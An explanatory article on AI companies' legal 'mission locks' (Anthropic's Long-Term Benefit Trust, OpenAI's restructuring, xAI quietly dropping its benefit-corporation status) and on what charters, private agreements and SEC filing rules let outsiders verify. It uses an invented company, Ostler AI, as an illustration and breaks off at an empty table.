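# Confidential Governance Documents and Whether Outsiders Can Verify AI Companies' Mission Locks

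## Mission locks and the documents that contain them

Some AI companies tell the public that law, and not only good intentions, holds them to a mission such as the long-term benefit of humanity. To check this, an outsider has to find out where the protection is written down and who can change it. The answer is rarely in one document and may be split among the company's founding papers, a contract among its investors, and the terms of a separate trust. The public can usually read only some of these.

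A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from dropping a company's stated public purpose. The word "lock" slightly overstates the protection, because somebody has the power to undo each arrangement described below. The arrangements differ in who has that power and how hard it would be to use.

Ordinary corporate law gives a mission little support. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2023 that these powers push directors to put stockholders' money first. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose directors must balance stockholders' money, the interests of the people the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from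 the law professor Stavros Gadinis. Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter was so far above the value estimated by the company's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors' duties obliged them to sell, even if they didn't trust him to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that distrust against the price.

Still, PBC status is more a permission than a constraint. As Anthropic has pointed out, it gives directors latitude but leaves them accountable only to stockholders. Since 2020, Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, has also let a simple majority of the voting stock end the status unless the company's own rules require more. A company that wants a firmer lock therefore has to give someone other than its ordinary investors some power over the board.

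### The structures of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave that hold to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a special share, Class T, which carries no economic rights but elects and removes a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counts seven board seats, four of them the trust's. The trust has less control over one of the four because, as Ortutay reported, the board's nominating committee has to consent to its nominee, and the founders looked set to control that committee. Stockholders fill the other three seats by a general vote. In that vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders (the Founder LLC) holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Other employees receive Class E stock, which votes only on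 limited matters. Anthropic filed the S-1, which US companies submit before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, with the trust's governing agreement among its exhibits. Four days earlier, a Wall Street Journal article, which ran in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), had still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the registration had taken effect, and trading began the next day.

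OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a limited liability company (LLC) that the nonprofit controlled. Its first plan for a new structure would have ended that control. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) described how she and her Californian counterpart pressed for a different structure, and in October 2025 the business became a PBC, OpenAI Group, still controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26%, plus a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's control, however, comes from a special class of stock, Class N, that elects the board. Anthropic also has a Class N, but it is the non-voting stock that partners such as Amazon and Google hold.

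### What each document holds

The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is a corporation's founding document. The company files it with the state, and anyone can order a copy. A charter is a natural place for a mission lock because it binds every stockholder, including those who never signed anything. Anthropic's charter contains the public benefit purpose, creates the Class T stock, and entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. OpenAI's charter goes further on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests, according to a summary of the charter in an agreement between the company and the California Attorney General (2025).

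Bylaws are a corporation's internal rules on meetings, committees and officers. They cannot contradict the charter, and they seldom contain a mission lock's main provisions. But they can affect whether anyone can use the lock, because they govern matters such as how stockholders call a vote. A private company has no general duty to publish its bylaws, though they sometimes become public in other ways. For example, OpenAI filed its nonprofit's founding documents with California's charity registry.

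An LLC has no charter of this kind. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement, and the state normally receives only a short certificate containing little more than the company's name and address. Delaware lets members decide most of what the agreement says, including what duties managers owe. OpenAI's former LLC used this freedom to put the charitable mission above all else, as the campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter opposing OpenAI's plans. The directors of a PBC only have to balance the mission against other interests, so converting the LLC into a PBC would have removed the safeguard unless someone wrote it into the new charter. After the restructuring, Not For Private Gain reported that the charter did make the mission the company's public benefit goal, as the attorneys general had required. A safeguard can therefore move from a private contract into a public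 record, and in principle it could also move the other way.

Anthropic's Founder LLC also has internal rules, which matter because of the votes it holds. Under one of these rules, described by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree.

A trust agreement sets out the trustees' powers and duties, how they are replaced, and how the trust can be changed or ended. Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees fail them. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law permits, and has no such beneficiaries, so its agreement has to name who may enforce it. The best early account is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel for the design. The company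 can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. Members of the public cannot, although the arrangement exists for their long-term benefit. Morley and colleagues also describe a further contract between the trustees and the company that lets the trustees request information, though the company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

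Investors also have their own contracts. In a voting agreement, stockholders promise to vote their shares in agreed ways, typically for directors whom particular investors or founders have chosen. An investors' rights agreement gives investors financial information, a chance to buy into later funding rounds and sometimes a veto over listed decisions. Either can contain a mission lock, though neither is an obvious place for one. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its trust, then called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", first appeared in the documents for its 2021 Series A, an early round of investment. More often, these contracts matter because they give someone a power that competes with the lock.

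A side letter is a separate contract that gives one investor terms the others may not have or know about. It can be a page long and needs only two signatures. Large financing contracts can have a similar effect without being called side letters. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) describes an agreement, filed as an exhibit to the S-1, that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's Anthropic shares carry no general vote, but a funding condition of this size might still influence management.

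The table sets out the usual position for a private US company. Individual documents depart from it.

| Document | Who signs or adopts it | Safeguards it can hold | Who normally amends it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | An officer signs; board and stockholders approve | Public purpose, special stock classes, rights to elect directors, supermajority votes | Board and stockholders together, sometimes with a separate vote for one class | Yes, on request to the state |
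| Bylaws | Board or stockholders | Rules for meetings, committees and calling votes | Stockholders, and usually the board too | Usually not before a stock market listing; some charities file theirs |
| LLC operating agreement | The members, often with the manager | Almost anything, including a duty to put the mission first | Whoever the agreement names, often a majority of members or the manager | Usually not |
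| Trust agreement | The trust's creator and the trustees | Purpose, trustees' powers and replacement, enforcement, ways to end the trust | Whoever the agreement names | Usually not |
| Voting agreement | Company, founders and major investors | Promises about who becomes a director or how to vote on a sale | Company plus a set share of the signatories | Usually not before a listing |
| Investors' rights agreement | Company and investors | Information rights and vetoes | Company plus a set share of the investors | Usually not before a listing |
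| Side letter | Company and one investor | An extra veto, an exemption, a right to information | The two signatories | Rarely; other investors may not know of it |

Anthropic's trust departs from the usual pattern of amendment. Morley and colleagues describe one set of procedures for amending the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company, which applied to any change that could materially alter the trust or its rights. Trustees and stockholders could agree on such a change, as could trustees and directors until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. A supermajority of stockholders (a required vote larger than one half) could also act without the trustees. A reader would have needed all of these documents to judge how firm the lock was, because the provisions for changing it were spread across them.

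### Documents that depend on one another

Lawyers draft these documents as a set, and one document often relies on a definition in another. The National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, publishes model contracts that many start-ups adapt. In its model voting agreement, NVCA (2024) takes the meaning of "Deemed Liquidation Event", part of the test for what counts as a sale of the company, directly from the charter. In a drafting note, the NVCA also reminds lawyers to set the agreement's voting threshold so that it does not conflict with the charter's protective provisions. Although the voting agreement is private, outsiders can read the charter terms it relies on because the charter is public.

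Anthropic's charter before the listing had references running the other way, from the charter to a private agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reproduced a clause in which a voting threshold depended on stock held by the "Founders", a term defined in the Voting Agreement, which was private. The term probably meant the seven co-founders, as most readers would guess. But someone counting votes would also need to know whether it covered a founder who had left or shares in a family trust, and they could not tell from the charter.

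The same problem affected a seat on the board. The charter referred to an "Electing Preferred Director", whose definition was again in the Voting Agreement, so loops, writing on 7 October 2026, could only assume that this was the director whom preferred stockholders elect. Earlier versions of the charter required either this director or a supermajority of the board to approve certain matters, but those matters were listed in another private agreement, so the public could know that a veto existed but not what it covered.

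Section 102(d) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter provision depend on facts outside the charter, as long as the charter makes clear how those facts affect the provision. A new definition in a private contract can therefore change the effect of a public charter clause without changing its wording.

A reference can also raise a doubt about the lock itself. loops noticed that Anthropic's charter did not count the trust's entry into the Voting Agreement as a transfer of its stock. This implied that the trust was a party to the agreement, and the purpose of a voting agreement is to commit its parties' votes. The trust may have promised to choose directors in a certain way, or its signature may have been routine. The charter did not show which, but it did show outsiders that there was a contract to ask for. They would not know to ask for a side letter that no public document mentions.

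### Content, completeness and compliance

People who ask whether a mission lock is real may be asking about its content, its completeness or compliance with it. Evidence about one of these can leave the others unresolved.

A summary of a mission lock does not establish what its terms provide. In 2023 Anthropic told the public that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This disclosed the override but not the number, which determines whether a few large investors could use it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post, draws on the charter obtained from Delaware, which supplied some of the missing thresholds, but still concludes that the unseen trust agreement holds "crucial answers". Exact wording also matters because some charters contain a "no impairment" clause, which forbids the company to get around the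 charter's specific provisions, and NVCA warns in the notes to its model charter that Delaware courts read these clauses narrowly. A broad statement of intent therefore probably can't be relied on to fill a gap in the specific terms.

Completeness means having the whole text in its current version. The version matters because a charter's purpose clause can change, as Anthropic's did. Willison (2026) found from copies of the state filings that the 2021 charter committed the company to AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later ones replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". The change may be harmless, but anyone who still quotes the 2021 wording is citing a purpose that no longer applies. The charter that loops analysed in early October 2026 was only a few weeks old, and loops correctly expected another amendment before the listing,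 to give the founders their special vote. Getting the whole text is harder than getting the latest version. Rijo reports that large parts of Anthropic's commercial exhibits are blacked out under an SEC rule for confidential details that are not material. A redaction at least shows where something is missing, but outsiders would see no sign of a side letter that the company never mentions, so no set of documents can by itself show that nothing else exists.

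Even perfect copies of every agreement would not show whether a company complies with them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns, citing events at OpenAI, against assuming that real power in an AI company matches power on paper. The PBC duty is especially hard to check because it requires balancing, and directors can defend very different decisions as balanced. Anthropic publishes some evidence in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which its president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trust contributes a closing commentary, but the company assesses itself, against a definition of success that it wrote.

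Outsiders can sometimes see conduct but still find it hard to interpret. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had put on Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in October. The vacancy left six directors, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trust's right to fill the seat was never in doubt, but no one could have learned from the charter or the trust agreement why it had not done so for five months.

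## How a safeguard can be changed without the public noticing

When Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board, the trust lost some of its influence there, although no agreement had changed. Most ways of weakening a mission lock do produce a document, but the public often cannot see it. An undisclosed amendment is a change to a safeguard that nobody tells the public about at the time. It need not be dishonest, because companies often revise their contracts, usually for routine reasons, and seldom announce it.

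Amending a Delaware charter requires approval from the board and the stockholders, and outsiders can easily detect the change by comparing the filed text with the last version. After Anthropic's amendment of September 2026, for example, loops noticed that the trust's 1,000 Class T shares had become a single share. The company had merged every thousand shares of the class into one, which probably made no difference because the trust's rights come from the class and not from the number of shares. Most other ways of changing a safeguard don't leave two public versions to compare.

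### Ways to weaken a lock

The simplest way is to amend the private agreement that contains the safeguard. The agreement specifies who must consent, perhaps the manager and a majority of the members for an LLC, or the trustees and the company for a trust. The signatories keep the amendment or a complete new version in their files and send nothing to the state. The cap on investors' profits in OpenAI's former LLC changed this way.

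The parties can usually amend the amendment clause itself. Suppose an operating agreement requires 90% of the members to approve a change to the mission, but only a bare majority to approve any other change. If the drafter forgot to apply the 90% rule to the amendment clause, a majority can first lower the 90% to 50% and then change the mission.

A private definition or list that the charter relies on can also change, typically with the consent of the company and a set share of the investors. Anthropic's earlier charters relied on such a list, of matters that needed approval from one particular director or, loops recalls, from 61% of the board, which means five directors on a board of seven. A signed amendment could have shortened the list. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but if the parties had removed 90% of the items, an outsider comparing successive charters would have found the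 61% clause unchanged.

A waiver can weaken a safeguard without changing even the private text. Someone who holds a right agrees not to use it, once or permanently, and the only record may be a letter between that person and the company. For instance, Anthropic's trust has a right to advance notice of model transfers, presumably, as loops suggests, so that it can respond through its directors. If the trustees waived notice for some kinds of transfer, the charter would read the same as before. A side letter can have the same effect by adding a promise, because an investor who has agreed to vote a certain way still appears to have a free vote. Trustees have legal duties that limit what they can waive, but no one can challenge a waiver they don't know about.

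A company can also weaken a voting threshold by changing who holds the votes. Suppose a charter requires 85% of the votes to remove a safeguard, and a stockholder loyal to the mission owns 16 million of the 100 million voting shares. Even if all the other stockholders vote for removal, they have only 84%. If the board then issues 10 million new voting shares to an investor who favours removal, the votes for removal rise to 94 million out of 110 million, or 85.5%, and the loyal stockholder can no longer block it. Issuing about 6.7 million shares would be enough to reach 85%.

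A board can usually issue shares that the charter already authorises without asking the stockholders. Before the listing, Anthropic's board could do so by a simple majority, according to loops. Some share issues triggered anti-dilution provisions unless the preferred stockholders' director approved, but those provisions compensate existing investors for a loss in the value of their stake and don't protect a mission. The company records the new shares in its private stock ledger. It has to file with the state only if it runs out of authorised shares or needs a new class, and the filing gives the number of shares and their rights but not their owners.

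Mergers and conversions replace the company itself. The board and usually the stockholders must agree, and the state receives a filing, but in Delaware this can be a short certificate, while the full merger agreement stays at the company's office. If a corporation converts into an LLC, the public can see that it converted but can't see the new rules, because the LLC's operating agreement is private. Delaware courts also treat a merger as a separate act from a charter amendment, so a class of stock with a veto over amendments may have no veto over a merger with the same result, unless the drafter covered both.

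Nevada has closed this gap for benefit corporations, its version of PBCs. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, a merger or conversion that ends the status needs approval from two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that otherwise have no vote. The same vote is required to delete the status from the charter or to sell all or nearly all the company's property outside the usual course of business. Without the rule on sales, a company could sell its models to an ordinary corporation, and the mission would stay with a company that no longer owned them. The exception for usual business probably still allows a company to license a model to somebody else.

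A safeguard can also change without any change to the rules, when the people who hold a power are replaced. The trustees of Anthropic's trust serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a majority of them could change the trust's outlook fairly quickly. A resolution or a letter of appointment records the change, and outsiders depend on the company to tell them about it. Anthropic does announce new trustees, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has noted. But when Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board, the company did not say who had chosen him, and loops inferred that it was the trust by eliminating the other possibilities.

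People may also not use a power they have, which requires no one's agreement and leaves no document. After Kreps left Anthropic's board, the trust's four-to-three majority became a three-to-three split. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, held one of the seats filled by common stockholders and had the tie-breaking vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the directors had split according to who chose them, the trust's side would have lost. Outsiders could see this change by counting the directors, but they could not have noticed if the trustees had stopped asking for information, or had read every notice and never objected.

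### The easiest available route

A company usually has several of these routes, and each needs only the agreement of a particular group of people. The lock is therefore only as strong as the easiest route. Requiring more people's agreement for one route does not help while another still requires only a few.

The easiest way to change a safeguard depends on who wants the change. An impatient investor would find it hard to go through the trustees, but trustees who have lost interest in the mission could make the change easily. A court would block some routes that look open on paper, such as a trustee selling a vote, but it can act only if someone with the right to sue finds out.

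Ostler AI, an invented company, has five directors. A mission trust with three trustees holds a special share that lets it elect and remove three of the directors, and the ordinary stockholders elect the other two. The public charter requires 85% of all stockholder votes to abolish the special share or change its rights. The unpublished trust agreement requires the trustees to choose directors who will put safety before profit. The table shows how much an outsider's conclusion about this mission lock can change as they obtain Ostler's documents one by one.

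| Newly revealed document | What it contains | Who could make Ostler drop its mission |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 85% of votes to abolish or change the special share | Holders of 85% of the votes |
| Trust agreement | A majority of the trustees and a majority of the board can together rewrite the trustees' instructions | Two trustees, who can appoint directors who agree with them |
| Voting agreement | The trust has promised one of its three seats to the chief executive's nominee | The nominee and the two stockholder-elected directors, who can outvote the trust's other two |
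| Side letter | The largest investor must consent to any change in the trust agreement | The same three directors, who have no need to change it |

The 85% rule stays in force throughout, so Ostler could truthfully quote it at every stage. The rule protects the special share, but the mission depends on how the trustees use that share. Once the trust agreement is published, outsiders can see that changing the safeguard requires only two trustees and the board's consent, rather than nearly all the stockholders. Two trustees can also dismiss any of the trust's three directors and appoint others more likely to consent.

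The voting agreement makes that manoeuvre harder, since the trustees now freely choose only two of the five directors. But it also gives management an easier route, because the other three directors can run the company as they like without changing any document. They would still have whatever legal duties Ostler's charter gives them, but if Ostler is a PBC, those duties only require them to balance the mission against other interests. The side letter puts a large investor in the way of any change to the trust agreement, but it doesn't restrain directors who need no such change.

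An outsider therefore can't assume that the private terms only add to the public ones. But not every hidden document is a loophole, since Ostler's side letter makes one route harder.

Before the listing, Anthropic's safeguards were also divided between public and private texts. The charter required the trust's own consent, as well as a supermajority of several classes, to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. Someone who had read only the charter would have thought that nobody could remove the trust against its will, and would have missed the stockholders' override, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a "failsafe" with a threshold that rises as the trust gains power. After finding no override provision in the charter, loops concluded that the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, whose amendment clauses are now public.

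### How xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status

The history of xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok chatbot, suggests that public filing would solve only part of the problem.

Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment, as well as shareholders. A corporation takes on this status by adding a statement to its articles of incorporation (its charter) and gives it up by deleting the statement. Both steps need approval from two-thirds of every class of shares, while Delaware requires only a simple majority. Giving up the status is slightly easier than taking it on, because shareholders who oppose taking it on can make the company buy their shares at market value, and the section on giving it up contains no matching right. That section also doesn't require the company to tell the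 public.

Musk's xAI began as an ordinary corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's online business portal, dates its formation to 9 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute dates the amendment that made it a benefit corporation to April 2023, and quotes the company's purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", a phrase that also appears in the statute. The press did not report the benefit corporation status until December, when the journalist Becky Peterson broke the news in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* tied her report to a filing from late November, which is hard to reconcile with the April date unless xAI filed more than once.

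In May 2024 xAI amended its articles again and removed the statement. Its public benefit corporation status was gone from Nevada's records by 9 May, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status*. Existing shareholders almost certainly knew, since two-thirds of each class had to approve the change. But xAI did not publicize it, and almost everyone else continued to describe the company as a public benefit corporation.

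xAI's own lawyers were among them. Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and xAI joined the case as a plaintiff on 14 November 2024. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk's lawyers called xAI "a Nevada benefit corporation" on the first page and a public benefit corporation twice more. They said xAI was suing to ensure that AI development "proceeds in a safe and responsible manner". A party must swear that a verified complaint is true. The description also helped the plaintiffs' case, which rested on the charge that OpenAI had broken a promise to serve the public.

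The same descriptions appear in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 May, a year after the change. The court had limited what the lawyers could alter in that version, and they may have carried the sentences over without rereading them. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* quotes a CNBC report that the lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, "appeared to be unaware of the change". An oversight seems more likely than a lie, because anyone could have exposed a lie by searching the state's records.

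For a long time nobody published the result of such a search. OpenAI had a strong reason to search, because Musk was accusing it of dropping a public mission, and his own company had dropped one six months earlier. Yet in its counterclaims of 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described xAI as a public benefit corporation in the same words as the complaint, down to the street address, probably because its lawyers had copied the description. In *From Algorithms to Altruism*, from about late 2024, the law firm Farrell Fritz wondered whether xAI's new investors had overlooked the risks of its benefit-corporation structure, which xAI had already given up.

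The error lasted into the following summer. On 5 May 2025 Fortune (2025) named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. In July the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in an index that compares AI companies' governance. The institute gave xAI's registered purpose as advancing "human scientific discovery", which does not match the purpose quoted in the index's later edition. The earlier entry probably came from something other than the current articles.

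The correction came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the courts and public advocacy to make new technologies safer. LASST uncovered the corporate filings, according to a news video on Dailymotion. It published its account on 25 August 2025, more than fifteen months after the change, and a CNBC report the same day made the news widely known. The evidence was the amendment, which had been publicly available in the Nevada secretary of state's files the whole time.

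xAI did not take the status up again when it merged with X, Musk's social network, TipRanks reports, and SpaceX later bought the combined company. The subject of xAI's commitments did come up when the OpenAI case went to trial in April 2026. As Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* recounts, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk thought it created some risk, and agreed that xAI had it too. He might have had to give the same answer about a benefit corporation, which is also a for-profit company.

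The public may not have lost much protection when xAI stopped being a benefit corporation. Nevada requires a benefit corporation's directors to consider the environment, but normally does not require them to rank it above other interests. The directors owe no damages if the company fails to produce its public benefit, and no duty to the people who were supposed to receive it. MediaPost, drawing on CNBC, links the change to the dozens of gas turbines that xAI began using at its Memphis data centre a month later, and mentions a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over alleged breaches of the Clean Air Act. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, and Memphis residents probably could not have used xAI's old status to stop the turbines.

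The xAI case shows how a change can be on the public record without public notice. A public record lets people confirm a change they already suspect, but it doesn't alert those who had no reason to look. Nevada's SilverFlume page lists each filing's date, number and document type. An amendment appears as a new row, and a reader has to open the document and compare it with the previous version to see that a sentence was removed. Benefit corporations must also send their shareholders an annual benefit report, and shareholders might have asked questions if those reports had stopped. But according to MediaPost, xAI had never delivered one.

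Most people who got xAI's status wrong were repeating something that had once been true. They could have avoided the mistake by ordering a new copy of the articles of incorporation before relying on them. They could not have checked this way if xAI had made its commitment in an LLC's operating agreement.

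## What the law makes public before and after a stock market listing

Delaware's free online company search shows less than Nevada's. It gives a company's name, file number, date of formation and registered agent, but no list of filings, so it would not have shown that an amendment like xAI's had been filed. To find out whether a charter has changed, outsiders have to buy a new copy from the state's Division of Corporations.

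### Private companies

A private Delaware corporation files its charter and an annual tax report that names its directors. If it raises money from investors, it normally also sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, that gives the size of the offering and names directors and executives. Neither the tax report nor Form D includes bylaws or contracts, which normally become public only if somebody publishes them or they come out in a lawsuit. A company can lose this privacy without listing, because it generally has to register with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 holders of record of one class of stock. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count towards the 2,000.

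An LLC discloses even less. Delaware doesn't require it to file an annual report, and the address on its short certificate is often that of a registered agent, a firm that receives legal papers for thousands of companies. An LLC can choose to become a "statutory public benefit LLC", which puts its purpose in the public certificate. But under the Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification*, the statement it must produce every two years on that benefit goes to its members.

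Delaware has no public register of trusts like Anthropic's. The state does record "statutory trusts", a different form that investment funds often use, but it receives only a short certificate, not the governing agreement. The terms of a private trust usually become public only if the parties publish them, the parties go to court over them, or a disclosure law requires it.

A PBC has to report on its mission, but only to its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a statement at least every two years, containing the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The charter or bylaws may require the company to publish the statement or obtain an outside certification, but the law requires neither. The statement also doesn't have to cover the rules that protect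 the mission, so a company could rewrite every amendment clause in its trust agreement and leave the change out of its report.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute also lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails, but in March 2025 the legislature narrowed the right, normally limiting inspection to a list of formal records, including the charter, bylaws, board minutes and the papers that directors received for a decision. Stockholders must describe what they want in reasonable detail, and the company can restrict how they use it.

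The shorter list still includes some of the documents that matter most for a mission lock. It covers any agreement that the charter incorporates by reference, which might have included the Voting Agreement whose definitions Anthropic's charter borrowed before the listing. It also covers contracts in which a company promises its stockholders to limit what it or its board will do. A contract between a company and its mission trust could qualify, since the trust holds stock, but a side letter between two investors would not. Many people who own start-up shares can't use the right in practice, because some companies make employees waive it. A stockholder who obtains a document under a confidentiality restriction can use it to check the lock but can't show it to anyone else.

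### Nonprofits

A US charity must disclose somewhat more about its rules than a private for-profit company. Most large charities file an annual tax return called Form 990, and they must give anyone who asks their last three returns and their application for tax exemption, which normally contains the founding documents. The return lists directors and related organisations. Charities must also use it to describe any significant changes to their governing documents, while private for-profit companies don't have to report such changes in a public return.

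A charity whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file its tax return, or November with an extension, so a change made to its governing documents in January 2026 need not appear until November 2027. Even then, the charity only has to describe the change, not supply the new text. State registers can fill this gap. California's posts founding documents and tax returns online, and the state's attorney general can demand papers that the register does not hold.

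These rules apply to the charity's own documents. If the mission lock is in the operating agreement of a for-profit subsidiary, as OpenAI's once was, the charity has to disclose the subsidiary but not the agreement on its tax return.

### The documents a listed company must file

A listing changes what a company must disclose, because federal law requires it to attach certain documents to its registration statement and later reports. The SEC's *17 CFR § 229.601* (2023), usually called Item 601 of Regulation S-K, specifies which ones. They always include the charter and bylaws, along with "instruments defining the rights of security holders". SEC staff read that category broadly, and in 2008 they advised that it included a company's resolution letting shareholders vote confidentially.

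Item 601 also covers voting trusts, in which stockholders transfer their shares to a trustee who votes them, and material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. A newly registered company must include such contracts from the previous two years, even if the parties have already carried them out. It generally must also file a contract with a director, an officer or a stockholder named in the registration statement, even one made in the ordinary course of business, unless the contract is immaterial. But the company has to file a contract only if it or a subsidiary is a party to it or has a beneficial interest in it. An agreement that founders sign only with one another can therefore fall outside the rule, even if it determines how they will cast most of the company's votes.

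Much depends on what counts as "material". The SEC staff's answers about reporting (SEC, 2017) use the Supreme Court's test, under which information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when making an investment decision. Investors care who controls a board, so many changes to a mission lock should count as material. A safeguard that matters to the public but hardly affects the value of the shares might not. One example could be the right of Anthropic's trust to advance notice of AI model transfers.

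A company may black out information in a material contract if the information is not material and the company keeps it private. It must mark each omission with brackets and state on the first page that it has left something out. Since 2019 companies have not needed the SEC's permission first, but the SEC can demand the full text and the company's reasons, and can make the company restore what it removed. Item 601 has a similar rule for merger plans but not for charters, bylaws or voting trusts. In those documents, companies may black out only personal details, such as home addresses, unless they get special permission.

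A company may leave out the schedules at the back of a contract unless they contain material information that it has not disclosed elsewhere. It must list what it omitted, but a missing schedule can still be harder to notice than a bracketed gap in the text. Such a schedule could list the decisions that need the trust's consent. A company can also file just one of several nearly identical contracts, with a note of the important differences. If ten investors have the same side letter, outsiders may see only one.

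### Announcements after the listing

A listed company files an annual report on Form 10-K and normally three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It must announce some events within four business days on the SEC's Form 8-K, which groups them into numbered items. Several of these items are relevant to a mission lock.

The clearest requirement is Item 5.03, under which a company that amends its charter or bylaws must file the text of the amendment, unless it already disclosed the proposal in a proxy statement, the document sent to stockholders before a vote. Item 3.03 covers material changes to the rights of holders of registered stock, including changes to another class of stock that limit those rights. Item 5.01 covers a change in control of the company.

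Item 5.02, which covers directors and senior officers, would have helped people trying to follow Anthropic's board before the listing. When a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sends about it. Jay Kreps resigned six months too early for this rule to apply, so no such filing shows whether he had a disagreement. When a new director joins without a vote at a stockholders' meeting, the company must disclose any arrangement under which someone selected them. That disclosure would have saved loops from having to work out by elimination who had chosen Chris Liddell. No item requires a company to announce that a trustee has left, because trustees are neither directors nor officers.

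Item 1.01 of Form 8-K is the main rule for private agreements. The company must report a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business, and any amendment that is material to it. The law firm guide *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (WilmerHale, 2024) explains that this includes oral agreements, and amendments to agreements that the company has never disclosed. The 8-K needs only a brief description, and the company can file the text with its next quarterly or annual report. According to the SEC staff, if an old agreement becomes material without any amendment, the company files it with that report and doesn't need an 8-K. Companies can announce other events voluntarily under Item 8.01.

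Form 8-K has an item for waivers of a company's code of ethics, but none that mentions waivers of a mission safeguard. A listed company may therefore have to disclose that it excused its chief executive from a conflict-of-interest rule, but not necessarily that its trustees gave up a right to information.

Proxy statements can reveal a change before it happens. A listed company that asks its stockholders to approve an amendment to its charter or another document must explain in the proxy statement the reasons for the amendment and its general effect. If the company's charter lets a majority holder approve an action in writing without a meeting, the company must normally send the other stockholders an information statement at least 20 days before the action takes effect. This matters at a company like Anthropic, where the Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general votes. These rules apply only when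 stockholders act, so a change that needs only the trustees and the board produces no proxy statement.

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares must normally report the stake on Schedule 13D and attach any written agreements about how they will vote the shares. People who already held their stake when the company listed can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G, which does not require those agreements.

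Some of these rules may soon weaken. The SEC (2026) proposed in May to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. At present, a material contract that a company amends in January should be public by about the middle of May, but with half-yearly reports the text could stay private until after June. The law firm King & Spalding quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying that staff are also "well underway" in exploring changes to Regulation S-K, which contains Item 601. In September the agency moved to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud, 2026). Those rules let a small stockholder make a company hold a vote on a request, for instance that it publish every amendment to its trust agreement.

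### If the parties amend a private agreement

Suppose Ostler AI, the invented company with a mission trust, lists its ordinary shares and files the trust agreement with its S-1. The next January, two of the three trustees and a majority of the board, with the largest investor's consent, delete the agreement's instruction to choose directors who will put safety before profit. That same month, Ostler's founders, who hold most of the ordinary votes through an LLC, amend the LLC's operating agreement so that the chief executive alone, rather than a majority of the founders, decides how the LLC votes. Ostler is not a party to the LLC's agreement, and neither change affects Ostler's charter or bylaws.

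| Filing rule | Change to the trust agreement | Change to the founders' LLC agreement |
|---|---|---|
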